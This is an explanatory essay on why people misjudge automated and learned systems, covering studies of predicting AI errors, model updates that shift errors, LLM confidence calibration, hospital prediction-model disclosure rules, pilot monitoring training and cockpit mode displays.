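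Some users try to check for a model change by asking the chatbot. In a post on OpenAI's forum, *All my GPT-5.6 windows reverted to 5.5 Thinking for 3 days*, a Plus subscriber reported that the chatbot now identified itself as GPT-5.5 in every conversation and gave an earlier knowledge cutoff. The subscriber concluded that OpenAI had moved the account to an older model. Both clues came from the model's own answers, so they are not independent. If the software gives the model its name, the answer may be correct. Otherwise, the model may produce the name of an earlier version because that name was common in its training text.

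Another forum thread, *Issue: Silent model downgrade*, contains a better kind of evidence. The poster reported that a debugging panel showed a request for GPT-5.6 going to GPT-5.5 mini. If the panel was genuine and the poster read it correctly, it recorded the routing separately from anything the model wrote. Neither report is confirmed, and even an accurate record of the switch wouldn't show whether a usage limit, a safety rule or a fault caused it.

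## Why are learned systems harder to form a mental model of?

Learned systems are harder to form a mental model of mainly because nobody, including their developers, has a written account of how they will behave. Users have to work out from experience where such a system fails, even if the provider never changes it. The argument that this is harder than learning a rule-based machine has four steps:

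1. An autopilot has a finite list of modes that its manufacturer can print. A learned component has no such list.
2. A learned component may fail at tasks that people expect it to handle.
3. Its output can change with the wording of a request, or by chance.
4. Retraining can move its errors to tasks it used to do well.

Some of these steps have much better evidence than others, and some also apply to conventional automation.

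### Nothing to print

A chatbot has a few modes, such as search on and search off, but a user who knew them all still could not tell which questions it answers correctly. The language model consists of billions of numbers and a procedure for combining them, and nobody, including its developers, could identify its mistakes by reading all of it.

Developers therefore have to test a system to find out what it has learned, as *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023) points out. They can then tell users how well it performs on particular kinds of cases. These descriptions are useful, but they cover only the kinds of cases that someone thought to test.

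Knowing how a learned system works doesn't let a user predict its individual errors. Someone who understands that a language model predicts the next word will know that it can invent a court case, but not which citations in a given answer are invented. *Mental Models of AI Agents in a Cooperative Game Setting* makes the same point after a large online study in which people played a game with an AI agent. Those who won more often had better estimates of the agent's abilities, though skilled players may simply be better at both winning and estimating.

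### Which failures can people learn?

People can learn where a machine fails if its failures are simple and consistent enough. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Beyond Accuracy* with a game in which online workers inspected objects on an assembly line. An AI called Marvin labeled each object as defective or not. A worker who accepted Marvin's label earned 4 cents if it was right and lost 16 if it was wrong. Pressing a "compute" button gave the correct answer but earned nothing. The researchers had generated the rule for defects at random, so workers could earn a high score only by learning which objects Marvin got wrong.

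In one version, Marvin failed on small circles. One worker learned to overrule it on small red circles but then wrongly trusted it on small blue ones. She learned to overrule it on those too, made another mistake on a red one, and then realised that colour didn't matter. Most of her wrong decisions came before round 45.

The researchers then made Marvin's failures harder to learn:

- **More kinds of failure.** Workers earned less when Marvin failed on two kinds of object (say, red squares and small circles) than when it failed on one.
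- **More features.** They generally earned less when the objects had more visible features, because there were more possible patterns to consider.
- **Less consistent failure.** When Marvin failed on only 85% or 70% of the objects in the problem group, and never outside it, workers still improved with practice. When it failed on 85% of the group and also on 15% of all other objects, the share of workers who chose correctly stayed close to 50%.

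Workers could still earn more by learning the last pattern. Accepting Marvin's verdict earned an average of 0.85 × 4 − 0.15 × 16 = 1 cent outside the problem group and lost an average of 13 cents inside it. But 1 cent is a small reward for risking 16, so some workers may have understood the pattern and pressed "compute" out of caution. Each condition also had only 25 workers before the researchers removed the lowest-scoring quarter as probable spam.

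The researchers decided where Marvin would fail, so it was not a learned system. The experiment therefore shows what kinds of failure people can learn, but not whether real learned systems fail in those ways.

### Failures in unexpected places

People often predict a machine's mistakes by imagining their own. According to *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (2025), people seem to use their own eyesight to judge what an image-recognition system can detect. This often works, but such systems also make mistakes that puzzle people. When a system fails on an image that looks easy, people tend to distrust it and underestimate how reliable it is.

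*Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) found that people expected an AI's abilities to be highly correlated, even after seeing evidence that they weren't. This is a reasonable assumption about a human colleague, since a person who can do calculus can nearly always add.

In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) studied how people generalise from one answer to another. Participants estimated how likely an unnamed language model was to answer a question correctly. They then saw how it had answered a different question and could revise their estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 of these judgements across 79 kinds of task.

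For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, seeing a model's answer to one changed nobody's expectations about the other. A correct answer about a television sitcom, for example, had little effect on how well people expected the model to do arithmetic. When people did generalise, they could be badly wrong. The language model Llama-2 70B correctly tracked which positions some football players held after a series of swaps. Participants who saw this answer became more confident that it would solve an almost identical problem about the same team, but it failed.

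Over-generalising can make a more capable model less useful. Vafa and colleagues imagine one model that can do only arithmetic, and another that can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus. Suppose a user has 100 questions of each type. If he realises that the first model can do only arithmetic, he gives it just the arithmetic questions and gets no wrong answers. If he assumes that the second model can do all mathematics, he gives it all 300 questions and gets 100 wrong answers.

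Whether this happens with real models is less clear. Vafa and colleagues scored eight models on how well people's expectations matched their answers. GPT-4 scored highest (0.569) for a user willing to rely on a model that is probably right, but lowest (0.379) for a user who requires 99% confidence. The much smaller Alpaca scored 0.392 at that threshold.

That gap is small, and the scoring makes it easy to misread. At the 99% threshold, a wrong answer counts 99 times as much as a right one, but the score is then divided by the total weight of the model's answers, so GPT-4 gets almost no credit for making fewer mistakes. The result means roughly that when GPT-4 was wrong, people were slightly more likely to have expected it to be right. It doesn't show that GPT-4's users would end up with more wrong answers than Alpaca's. The expectations were also estimates from a program fitted to the survey,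 each based on seeing a single answer.

Longer use should correct some of these expectations, but people may not judge a model only by its results. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026), participants received different descriptions of a model before using it to generate images, write outreach messages and invent acronyms. The models also varied in quality. The paper concludes, in its subtitle, that users' evaluations "reflect expectations more than performance".

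### The same request, a different result

Randomness makes a chatbot's failures less consistent, and inconsistent failures made it hard for Marvin's users to form a mental model. O'Brien and colleagues cite a study in which students were "alarmed" that resubmitting a prompt could produce a different program. They also note that adding a blank space or an irrelevant sentence to a prompt can change a language model's output.

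Learned systems don't have to behave randomly. Developers can make a language model give the same answer each time it receives the same prompt, and many hospital risk models give the same score whenever they receive the same data. Sensitivity to wording is harder to remove, because a model that always gives the same answer to one prompt may still give a different answer when the prompt is reworded.

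The most detailed recent test covers AI agents, which are language models that use other software to carry out tasks such as managing a database. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) evaluated 15 models on two sets of tasks and measured consistency by running each task several times. If an agent succeeds on a share *p* of its attempts at a task, its consistency for that task is (2*p* − 1)², which is 1 if every attempt has the same outcome and 0 if half succeed.

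Two agents with the same accuracy can have very different consistency scores. Suppose one agent always succeeds on 80 of 100 tasks and always fails on the other 20. Its consistency is 1, and users can learn which 20 tasks to avoid. If another agent succeeds on 80% of its attempts at every task, its consistency is only 0.36, and users can't learn from experience which attempts will fail.

Rabanser and colleagues found that reliability had improved only slightly over 24 months of model releases, while accuracy had risen faster. They define reliability as a combination of consistency, resistance to disruptions and the quality of the agent's stated confidence. The study appeared in February 2026, so it doesn't cover models released since then.

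Their measure of sensitivity to wording could miss changes in which tasks an agent fails, because it divides the agent's accuracy on reworded requests by its accuracy on the originals. An agent that failed on 20 tasks before the rewording and on 20 different tasks afterwards would get a perfect score, but a user who expected the same results as before would be wrong about 40 tasks.

### When an update moves the errors

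An update can cause the same problem by fixing some errors and introducing others. Bansal and colleagues describe a measure of this called backward compatibility, which is the share of cases the old model got right that the new model also gets right.

Suppose the old model is right on 800 of 1,000 cases and the new one on 850, but the new one fails on 60 of the original 800. Its compatibility, the share of the old model's correct cases that it also gets right, is 740/800, or 92.5%. It also gets 110 cases right that the old model got wrong. A user who relied on the old model's strengths has no reason to expect the 60 new errors.

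In Marvin's game, updating to a more accurate model could lower a user's earnings until he learned its new weaknesses. A user who knew the old model perfectly would accept its 800 correct answers, check the rest, and earn $32. If he kept the same habits after the update, he would earn $29.60 from the 740 correct answers and lose $9.60 on the 60 wrong ones, leaving $20. If he relearned the model perfectly, he would earn $34.

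Accuracy alone doesn't show how disruptive an update will be. With the same two accuracies, compatibility could range from 81%, if the old model was right on all 150 cases the new one gets wrong, to 100%, if the old model was wrong on all of them too.

*A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019) tested this with people. Halfway through a 150-round game, the researchers replaced an AI that was right 80% of the time with one that was right 85% of the time. Performance improved if the update was compatible but fell if it wasn't, even though the new AI was more accurate. The researchers also simulated updates in three real-world domains and found that compatibility could be surprisingly low when a model learned from more data. Developers can train a model to avoid the new errors that make an update incompatible, but they may have to give up some accuracy.

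Cars now receive updates over the air, so a driver's car may behave differently from one day to the next. An update notice can list changes such as the new alerts in Tesla's 2023 recall, but not every place where a retrained component for recognising lanes or vehicles will do worse.

On a hypothetical commute with 40 junctions, the car handles 38 well, and the driver has learned to be ready at the other two. After an update, the car handles those two but fails at one of the 38. It now fails at one junction instead of two, but the driver has learned to relax there. Level 2 assistance still requires him to supervise everywhere. The experiments on updates used a game, so they can't show how large this effect is on the road.

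The developers of a retrained model may not know where its new errors are, so they may be unable to warn users about them. Updates to written rules can also leave people with an outdated mental model, as happened at the FAA when Boeing expanded MCAS. But Boeing's engineers knew which limit they had raised, so the company could have told the FAA exactly what had changed.

### Can the model warn its users?

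Users wouldn't need to predict a model's failures if it reliably indicated when it was likely to be wrong. Language models do produce useful information about this, but much of it doesn't reach the user.

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compared how confident three models were in their answers with how confident readers were in those answers. A model's confidence here is the probability it assigns to its answer being correct, which chatbots don't normally display. Participants saw the answer with an explanation and estimated the chance that it was right.

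A model's own confidence was higher for a correct answer than for an incorrect one about 75% to 78% of the time (an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.78). People's confidence in the model's answers was higher for the correct one 59% to 60% of the time, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. People also tended to overestimate the models' accuracy on the multiple-choice questions.

Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. Explanations that began with a phrase such as "I am not sure" made them less confident. When the researchers selected responses whose wording matched the model's actual confidence, people's judgements became more accurate, but their own answers to the questions did not.

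The questions were difficult for the participants, most of whom had no expertise in the subjects. The models were GPT-3.5, PaLM2 and a version of GPT-4o, all now old. The researchers also deliberately included many questions on which the models had low confidence, so the gap may be smaller in everyday use.

Later tests suggest that newer models still have the problem. Moore (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, found that recent models were overconfident on average, most of all on hard tasks, but underconfident on the easiest. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) asked models to estimate their probability of success on 1,140 programming tasks before attempting them. Every model overestimated it, but most were better than chance at distinguishing the tasks they could do from those they couldn't. Anthropic's Claude models were improving at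 this, while the GPT and Llama models showed no trend.

A user could therefore treat a model's stated confidence as a rough guide to which answers to check first. It would be a mistake to read "90% sure" as a 90% chance that the answer is correct, just as it would be to read an Epic sepsis score as the percentage chance of sepsis.

### Is conventional automation any easier?

Conventional automation is already too complex for its operators to hold in mind, which is the best-supported objection to the four-step argument. The evidence comes from the size of an airliner's autoflight diagrams, the long list of conditions for BMW's Level 3 system, and the answers that pilots gave Mauro and colleagues.

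A rule-based machine can seem random. Degani and Heymann's autopilot followed fixed rules, but a pilot who had missed the start of a capture couldn't predict whether dialling in a lower altitude would cancel it. Bansal and colleagues describe the same problem with learned systems. If a model uses information that a doctor can't see, cases that look identical to the doctor can have different results.

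Learning may therefore add less difficulty for the operator than the argument suggests. It makes a greater difference to the system's designers, who could help the operator. Rushby's program could explore every state in his small description of the MD-88 autopilot, and a designer could use the result to correct the rules, the display or the manual. Developers of a learned component can test millions of cases and still not know what it will do in a case they haven't tested.

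This difference follows from how the two kinds of system work. None of the experiments above compared how well people understood a rule-based system and a learned system for the same task. Little research compares different patterns of AI error either, according to *Navigating AI Errors* (2026).

Another objection is that users can question a learned system in plain language. A pilot can't ask most autopilots what they would do if he dialled in 6,000 feet, but a chatbot's user can ask it to explain an answer. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) tested whether such explanations are useful. People saw GPT-4's answer to a yes-or-no question and predicted its answer to a related one, first without its explanation and then with it.

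The explanations improved people's predictions, although some of the gain may have come from looking at the question a second time. When language models made the predictions, the explanations helped a weaker model about twice as much as a stronger one. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) also found that explanations helped predict the behaviour of every model it evaluated, but it too used another model rather than people to make the predictions.

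An explanation can help users predict a model's answers even if it doesn't accurately describe how the model reached them. O'Brien and colleagues mention a developer who was confident that a model's explanation of its code would faithfully reflect its reasoning. Steyvers and colleagues' finding about long explanations suggests that such confidence is easy to produce. The evidence supports using a chatbot's explanations to anticipate its answers, but not to verify them.

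How rarely a system fails may also matter more than whether people can predict its failures. Rabanser and colleagues hold the opposite view, that predictable failures are better than rare but unpredictable ones. They take this principle from safety engineering and do not test it. They also cite an Anthropic survey of more than 80,000 people in which unreliability was the most common concern about AI, but that category combined errors with the work of checking for them.

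Whether predictability or accuracy matters more depends on the cost of a mistake. Suppose a predictable AI is right on 80% of cases and its user knows which ones. With Marvin's payments, the user earns an average of 3.2 cents per case by accepting those answers and checking the rest. If the user accepts every answer from an unpredictable AI that is right with probability *p*, the average is 4*p* − 16(1 − *p*) cents, which exceeds 3.2 cents only if *p* is above 96%. If a mistake costs $4 instead of 16 cents, *p* has to be above 99.8%.

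The only cost of checking in this game is the lost 4 cents. Where checking is slow or expensive, the unpredictable AI could be the better choice at a lower accuracy than it needs here. If nobody can check, as when a car has to react within half a second, knowing that it is about to fail may not help.

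## Do better manuals, training and displays correct the misunderstanding?

Better manuals, training and displays may each help, but the measured gains are modest, and many experiments tested something easier than understanding. Airline pilots caught more problems in a simulator after an hour of training, but practice may explain some or all of the improvement. A redesigned flight display helped people notice more mode changes, but the experimenters did not score whether people knew what the modes meant. Manuals have the weakest record, because people have to read and understand them, then remember them at the right moment.

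### Documentation for prediction models

A document can correct a mental model only if it contains the relevant facts. Stanford's *Flying in the Dark* describes a study of widely used hospital models, which had not yet been peer-reviewed at the time. The study found that most of the models' documentation contained little information about whether anyone had tested them for fairness, unintended bias or long-term reliability. Long-term reliability matters because many models become less accurate over time, and some give more and more false alarms. A clinician who learned the false alarm rate from an old document could be relying on an outdated figure.

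Documentation can also be hard to follow. At a 2025 workshop, 24 people from several professions assessed the documentation of a machine-learning model that predicts sepsis, and on average they understood 65% of it. The main obstacles were jargon, unexplained abbreviations, missing context and densely presented data. The participants asked for simpler language, clearer explanations and visual aids, but their suggestions don't show how much these changes would improve understanding. The average also doesn't show which parts people missed. This matters because a nurse who doesn't realize that the score is not a probability may misread every alert, whereas failing to follow the description of the software would do little harm.

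The review *Progress in sepsis prediction models* proposes a much shorter list of what clinicians need to know. They should understand that a model can rank patients well and still give inaccurate probabilities, that every alert threshold trades missed cases against false alarms, and that false alarms are unavoidable in early warning systems. Knowing this would correct the belief that a score of 37 means a 37% chance. But the list leaves out how a score can depend on what clinicians do. A doctor who had learned all three points could still send home a pneumonia patient with asthma because the model rated the risk as low.

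### The US disclosure rule

The United States has required developers of certified health-record software to document the prediction models they supply with it. According to HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024), developers had until 31 December 2024 to provide "source attributes", which include a model's output, its intended use, out-of-scope uses, and descriptions of its training and test data. The information had to be in plain language, but a developer could put it behind a link.

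The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) runs the certification programme. Its *Decision Support Interventions* explains that the duty covers any predictive tool supplied as part of a certified product, even if another company built the tool. That gave the duty a wide reach, as 99% of US hospitals reported having a certified record system in 2024. On ONC's wording, though, the developer's duty would not cover a model that a hospital built for itself, as Duke did with Sepsis Watch.

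In December 2025, ONC proposed removing these requirements, which it also called "model card" requirements. Reed Smith's *HTI-5 Proposal Signals Health IT Deregulation and FHIR-First Interoperability* reports that the agency cited a lack of demonstrated clinical utility and the White House's policy of deregulating AI. The American Hospital Association asked ONC to keep the requirements unchanged, according to TechTarget's *Industry groups weigh in on HTI-5 proposed rule*.

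ONC dropped many of its other proposals but went ahead with removing the source-attribute requirements. Its final rule, published in October 2026, removes them from 28 December 2026, along with a duty to manage the risks of predictive tools. According to National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification*, the agency did this partly because developers had reported that most clinical users did not engage with the information.

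That report is plausible, since a busy clinician has little reason to follow a link during a shift. If one clinician in five opened a document and understood 65% of it, the average clinician would take in 13%. But the report comes from companies that save money when the duty ends. It also gives little evidence on whether the information helped those who did read it. A hospital committee choosing a model could use a description of its training data even if no bedside nurse saw it.

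Hospitals can still ask for the information when they buy software. Legal 500's *ONC’s HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course* (2026) says many of the capabilities dropped from certification will probably depend on contracts and market expectations, and advises providers to review their agreements. A large hospital system has more bargaining power than a small rural one.

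### An hour of training for pilots

Aviation is a good place to study the effects of training because airlines can require their pilots to train. In *The Effects of Training and Flight Director Use on Pilot Monitoring Performance* (2021), Billman, Mumaw and colleagues gave 19 first officers from a major US airline an hour of individual instruction. Each pilot flew two descents in a Boeing 737 simulator before the instruction and two after it.

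The four descents contained 15 planned problems, six of which involved an unsuitable autopilot mode. Others included a false signal for the descent path and a wrong altimeter setting. The captain, who was secretly working with the researchers, made scripted mistakes and left the first officer to notice them.

The instruction drew on the earlier review by Mumaw and colleagues and taught monitoring as a cycle with three steps:

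1. Decide what you most need to know about the aircraft's present or future path.
2. Find the relevant information and compare it with what you expected.
3. Decide whether to act or to check something else.

The pilots answered questions, drew the cycle, and watched a video of another pilot flying part of the same route. They then described what that pilot should have monitored, where to find the information, and what to tell the captain.

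The researchers scored each response from 1 (clearly unacceptable) to 4 (ideal). The average rose from 2.80 before the training to 3.23 after it. Thirteen pilots improved, five got worse and one stayed the same. The pilots solved 80 problems before the training and 103 after it, out of about 142 planned each time. They were no faster at the problems they solved.

One pair of descents was harder than the other. Pilots who flew the harder pair first improved by 0.68 points, while those who flew the easier pair first improved by 0.11. If the difference in difficulty raised the first figure by as much as it lowered the second, the underlying improvement was their average, about 0.4 points.

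It isn't clear that the training caused this improvement. The researchers did not have the resources for a control group that flew all four descents without instruction, so some or all of the gain may have come from practice. The pilots also flew with the same captain both times. They had seen him make several mistakes in the first session, so they had good reason to watch him more closely in the second. The second session followed immediately, so the experiment can't show whether the improvement would last a month.

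The results for individual problems suggest that mode awareness is more than one skill. In one descent, the captain stayed in VNAV (vertical navigation) when he should have changed modes, and only five of the 16 pilots scored on this problem handled it acceptably. In another descent, he failed to arm the approach mode. All 18 pilots scored on that problem dealt with it, though most fell short of the ideal response. These figures combine pilots who faced the problem before the training with those who faced it afterwards.

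### Does experience do the job instead?

Flying more did not seem to help these pilots. Before the training, those with more flight hours tended to score slightly worse (a correlation of −0.41), although with 19 people this could be chance. Billman and colleagues chose pilots who were fairly new to the airline, but their median was 7,000 flight hours, so few were beginners. Mauro and colleagues also found that flight hours did not explain which pilots understood automation surprises.

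These results count against the idea that experience alone corrects a wrong mental model, but they don't show that experience entrenches one. Showing that would require following the same people over time. An experienced pilot may also have learned on older aircraft, or have stopped checking things that rarely go wrong.

The instruction did not cover what each mode does. A pilot who has learned to ask "will we start down on time?" still needs to know whether the active mode will make the aircraft descend. Pilots can also know about a failure without having practised the response in a simulator. The crew of Ethiopian Airlines 302 had access to a bulletin on the failure they faced, but reading it would not have given them that practice.

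Drivers rarely get training in how to use automated systems. Someone who borrows or rents a car, or buys one used, may never have had the system explained. Mueller, Reagan and Cicchino (2021), in *Addressing driver disengagement and proper system use*, conclude that Level 2 systems should be intuitive to all users, whether or not they have been trained.

### Making mode changes easier to see

A display can make a mode change easier to notice, or it can show what the mode does as well as its name. In *Augmented Visualization Cues on Primary Flight Display Facilitating Pilot’s Monitoring Performance*, Li, Horn and colleagues (2020) tried to do both by adding a green border around the airspeed, altitude or heading whenever the automation was controlling that value. A pilot looking at the airspeed could then see whether the automation was controlling it without first interpreting the mode labels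 at the top of the display.

Twenty people with between 40 and 11,000 hours of flight experience watched a simulated Boeing 777 approach to London Gatwick with the standard display and with the borders. They had to call out changes in speed and altitude as well as every change of mode label. The automation made several changes that a pilot would not normally expect during a landing.

Participants called out an average of 3.5 mode changes with the standard display and 4.8 with the borders. The scenario included six label changes, two of them simultaneous. If the researchers counted each separately, the borders cut the average number of misses from 2.5 to 1.2, which is a large improvement in behaviour and not only in opinions.

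The task was easier than a real flight in one important way, because the participants knew they had to report mode changes. They were also watching a recording and could not control the aircraft. The researchers asked them only to notice that a label had changed, so someone who correctly called out "V/S" would have scored a point even without knowing what that mode did.

The participants also rated the task as less demanding with the borders, and their glances were shorter, at 0.39 seconds instead of 0.46. Shorter glances may mean the display was easier to read, but they are weak evidence of understanding. In the desktop experiment by Diez and colleagues, pilots tended to look longer at the indications they later remembered correctly.

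An earlier test of the same borders, in which eight of the 20 participants were engineers rather than pilots, also found shorter glances and lower workload ratings. The benefit varied between flight situations, and the standard display worked well enough when participants had little else to do. Participants without flight experience adapted to the borders better than the pilots, probably because they had no habits to unlearn. That could make a new display harder to introduce in an airline than in a laboratory.

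Another option is to move the labels to the panel where pilots select the modes, so that a pilot who presses a button can see the result nearby. *The evaluation of pilot’s situational awareness during mode changes* (Li, White and colleagues, 2016) tested this in a Boeing 747 simulator with 19 professional pilots, private pilots and aerospace engineers. The new position led to shorter fixations and smaller pupils than the usual one, which the researchers took as signs of better awareness and lower workload, though neither measure shows that people made fewer mode errors.

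In the NASA training study, pilots' scores improved after the training, but an initial inspection of the eye-tracking data showed no change in where they looked. This is a reason for caution about using gaze to judge performance, since gaze may also change without performance improving.

The choice of display has so far made little measurable difference to drivers' understanding. Kim, Nordhoff and colleagues found no significant effect in their online study of 1,080 users of Level 2 systems. Mueller and colleagues recommend reminders that use more than one sense and escalate if a driver stops paying attention. Such reminders could have helped the driver at Key Largo by making him look up, even if he still believed the car would brake. But a driver who is watching the road may never trigger them and still be wrong about what the car will do.

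### Explaining a score or an answer

An explanation attached to a prediction is also a kind of display. One common method, Shapley values, divides a score among the inputs that produced it. It adds a patient's inputs to the calculation one at a time, in every possible order, and averages how much each one changes the score.

Suppose a model gives an average patient a score of 10. Another patient's lactate level alone would raise the score to 20, her heart rate alone would raise it to 14, and the two together raise it to 30.

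| Order | Added by lactate | Added by heart rate |
|---|---|---|
| Lactate first | 10 | 10 |
| Heart rate first | 16 | 4 |
| Average | 13 | 7 |

The display would attribute 13 points to lactate and 7 to heart rate, which together account for the rise from 10 to 30.

Clinicians can read such displays. In an experiment with a sepsis model, 15 nurses and 15 doctors or other providers each assessed eight cases, and they interpreted the Shapley values correctly in 235 of 240 assessments (98%). The figure for the sepsis documentation was much lower, at 65%, but reading a few bars or numbers is easier than understanding a whole document. The clinicians also said whether the values improved their understanding of how the model reached its result. Their answers measure how well they felt they understood the model, and they could have been wrong.

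Reading the explanation correctly doesn't prevent the most serious mistakes. The 13 points describe the model's calculation and don't show that lactate is making the patient ill, so a clinician could interpret the number correctly and still expect the danger to pass once the lactate falls.

Shapley values could correct some other mistakes. If a model used orders for blood cultures as an input, the display could show a doctor that his own order had raised the score, and he would know not to count his suspicion twice. In the pneumonia example, it could show that asthma had lowered the predicted risk. A doctor who knew that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous would have a reason to question the prediction, but one who trusted the model might find the same display reassuring.

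Chatbots usually have no such breakdown, so their providers rely on words. A standing notice that a chatbot can make mistakes may make users more careful in general, but it can't help them decide which answer to check, because it appears under correct and incorrect answers alike. A statement of uncertainty that varies with the chance of error can help them decide. Even then, people may do no better at the task itself. In Steyvers and colleagues' experiment, the matched wording improved only participants' judgement of the model's answers.

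### Why a good remedy can miss the problem

A remedy that works for one kind of mistake can leave another untouched.

| Remedy | Wrong about the current state | Wrong about what the state does | Wrong about which functions exist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label or light for the mode | Helps a person who looks at it | Does not help | Does not help with functions that have no label |
| Border around controlled values | Helps a person who looks at the value | Shows what the automation controls now, but not what it will do next | Does not help |
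| Manual | Cannot show which mode is active now | Helps a person who reads and remembers it | Helps if it lists every function |
| Training in what to check and when | May help | May help if the person knows what the mode does | Does not help |

The green borders would probably have helped on Asiana 214. The border around the airspeed would presumably have disappeared when the autothrottle went into HOLD, so a pilot who had never understood HOLD could have seen that nothing was maintaining his speed.

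They would probably not have helped the Boeing 747 pilots whose aircraft failed to descend, because the border around the altitude would have looked the same in VNAV ALT and VNAV PTH. The pilots needed to know that in VNAV ALT the aircraft would not start descending by itself.

They could have read this in a manual, but they would have had to remember it when they typed in a new cruising altitude. Training in monitoring could have prompted them to ask whether the aircraft would descend, but it could not have given them the answer. A message such as "will not descend automatically" would have dealt with both problems. Degani and Heymann suggested a similar display for altitude capture, which shows whether the aircraft will level off. But designers have to predict which questions pilots will need answered, and each new message competes with the others for attention.

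A clearer signal can even strengthen a false belief. A driver who thinks that Autopilot brakes for every obstacle, even with his foot on the accelerator, will correctly conclude from a bright "Autopilot on" symbol that the system is on, and feel reassured that it will brake.

### Removing the mode

Removing a mode prevents pilots from confusing it with another. Without flight path angle mode, the Air Inter captain could not have mistaken 3.3 degrees for 3,300 feet per minute. But pilots would then have had to work out the rate of descent themselves and keep revising it as their ground speed changed. Holding an angle of 3.3 degrees takes about 850 feet per minute at a ground speed of 145 knots and about 700 at 120. Doing this arithmetic at a busy time would introduce another source of error.

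A system can hide the choice of mode and still have modes. The GPT-5 router, for example, gave ChatGPT users fewer decisions to make but still sent their messages to different models.

Billman and colleagues also tested whether the monitoring pilot would look around more during an automatic approach without the flight director, a guide on the main display that shows where to steer. They expected pilots to spend less time looking at that display. Instead, the share of time rose from 41% to 49%, just short of statistical significance. Switching off the guide had no detectable effect on how well pilots handled the planned problems.

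Cars offer a more promising version of this remedy. Mueller and colleagues recommend that a Level 2 system limit itself to the conditions it was designed for. Drivers would then not have to remember which roads are suitable, because the car would not steer on the others. They would lose some assistance on roads where it might have worked. The limit would also add an indirect mode change wherever a suitable road ends, and drivers would have to notice that the car had stopped steering.
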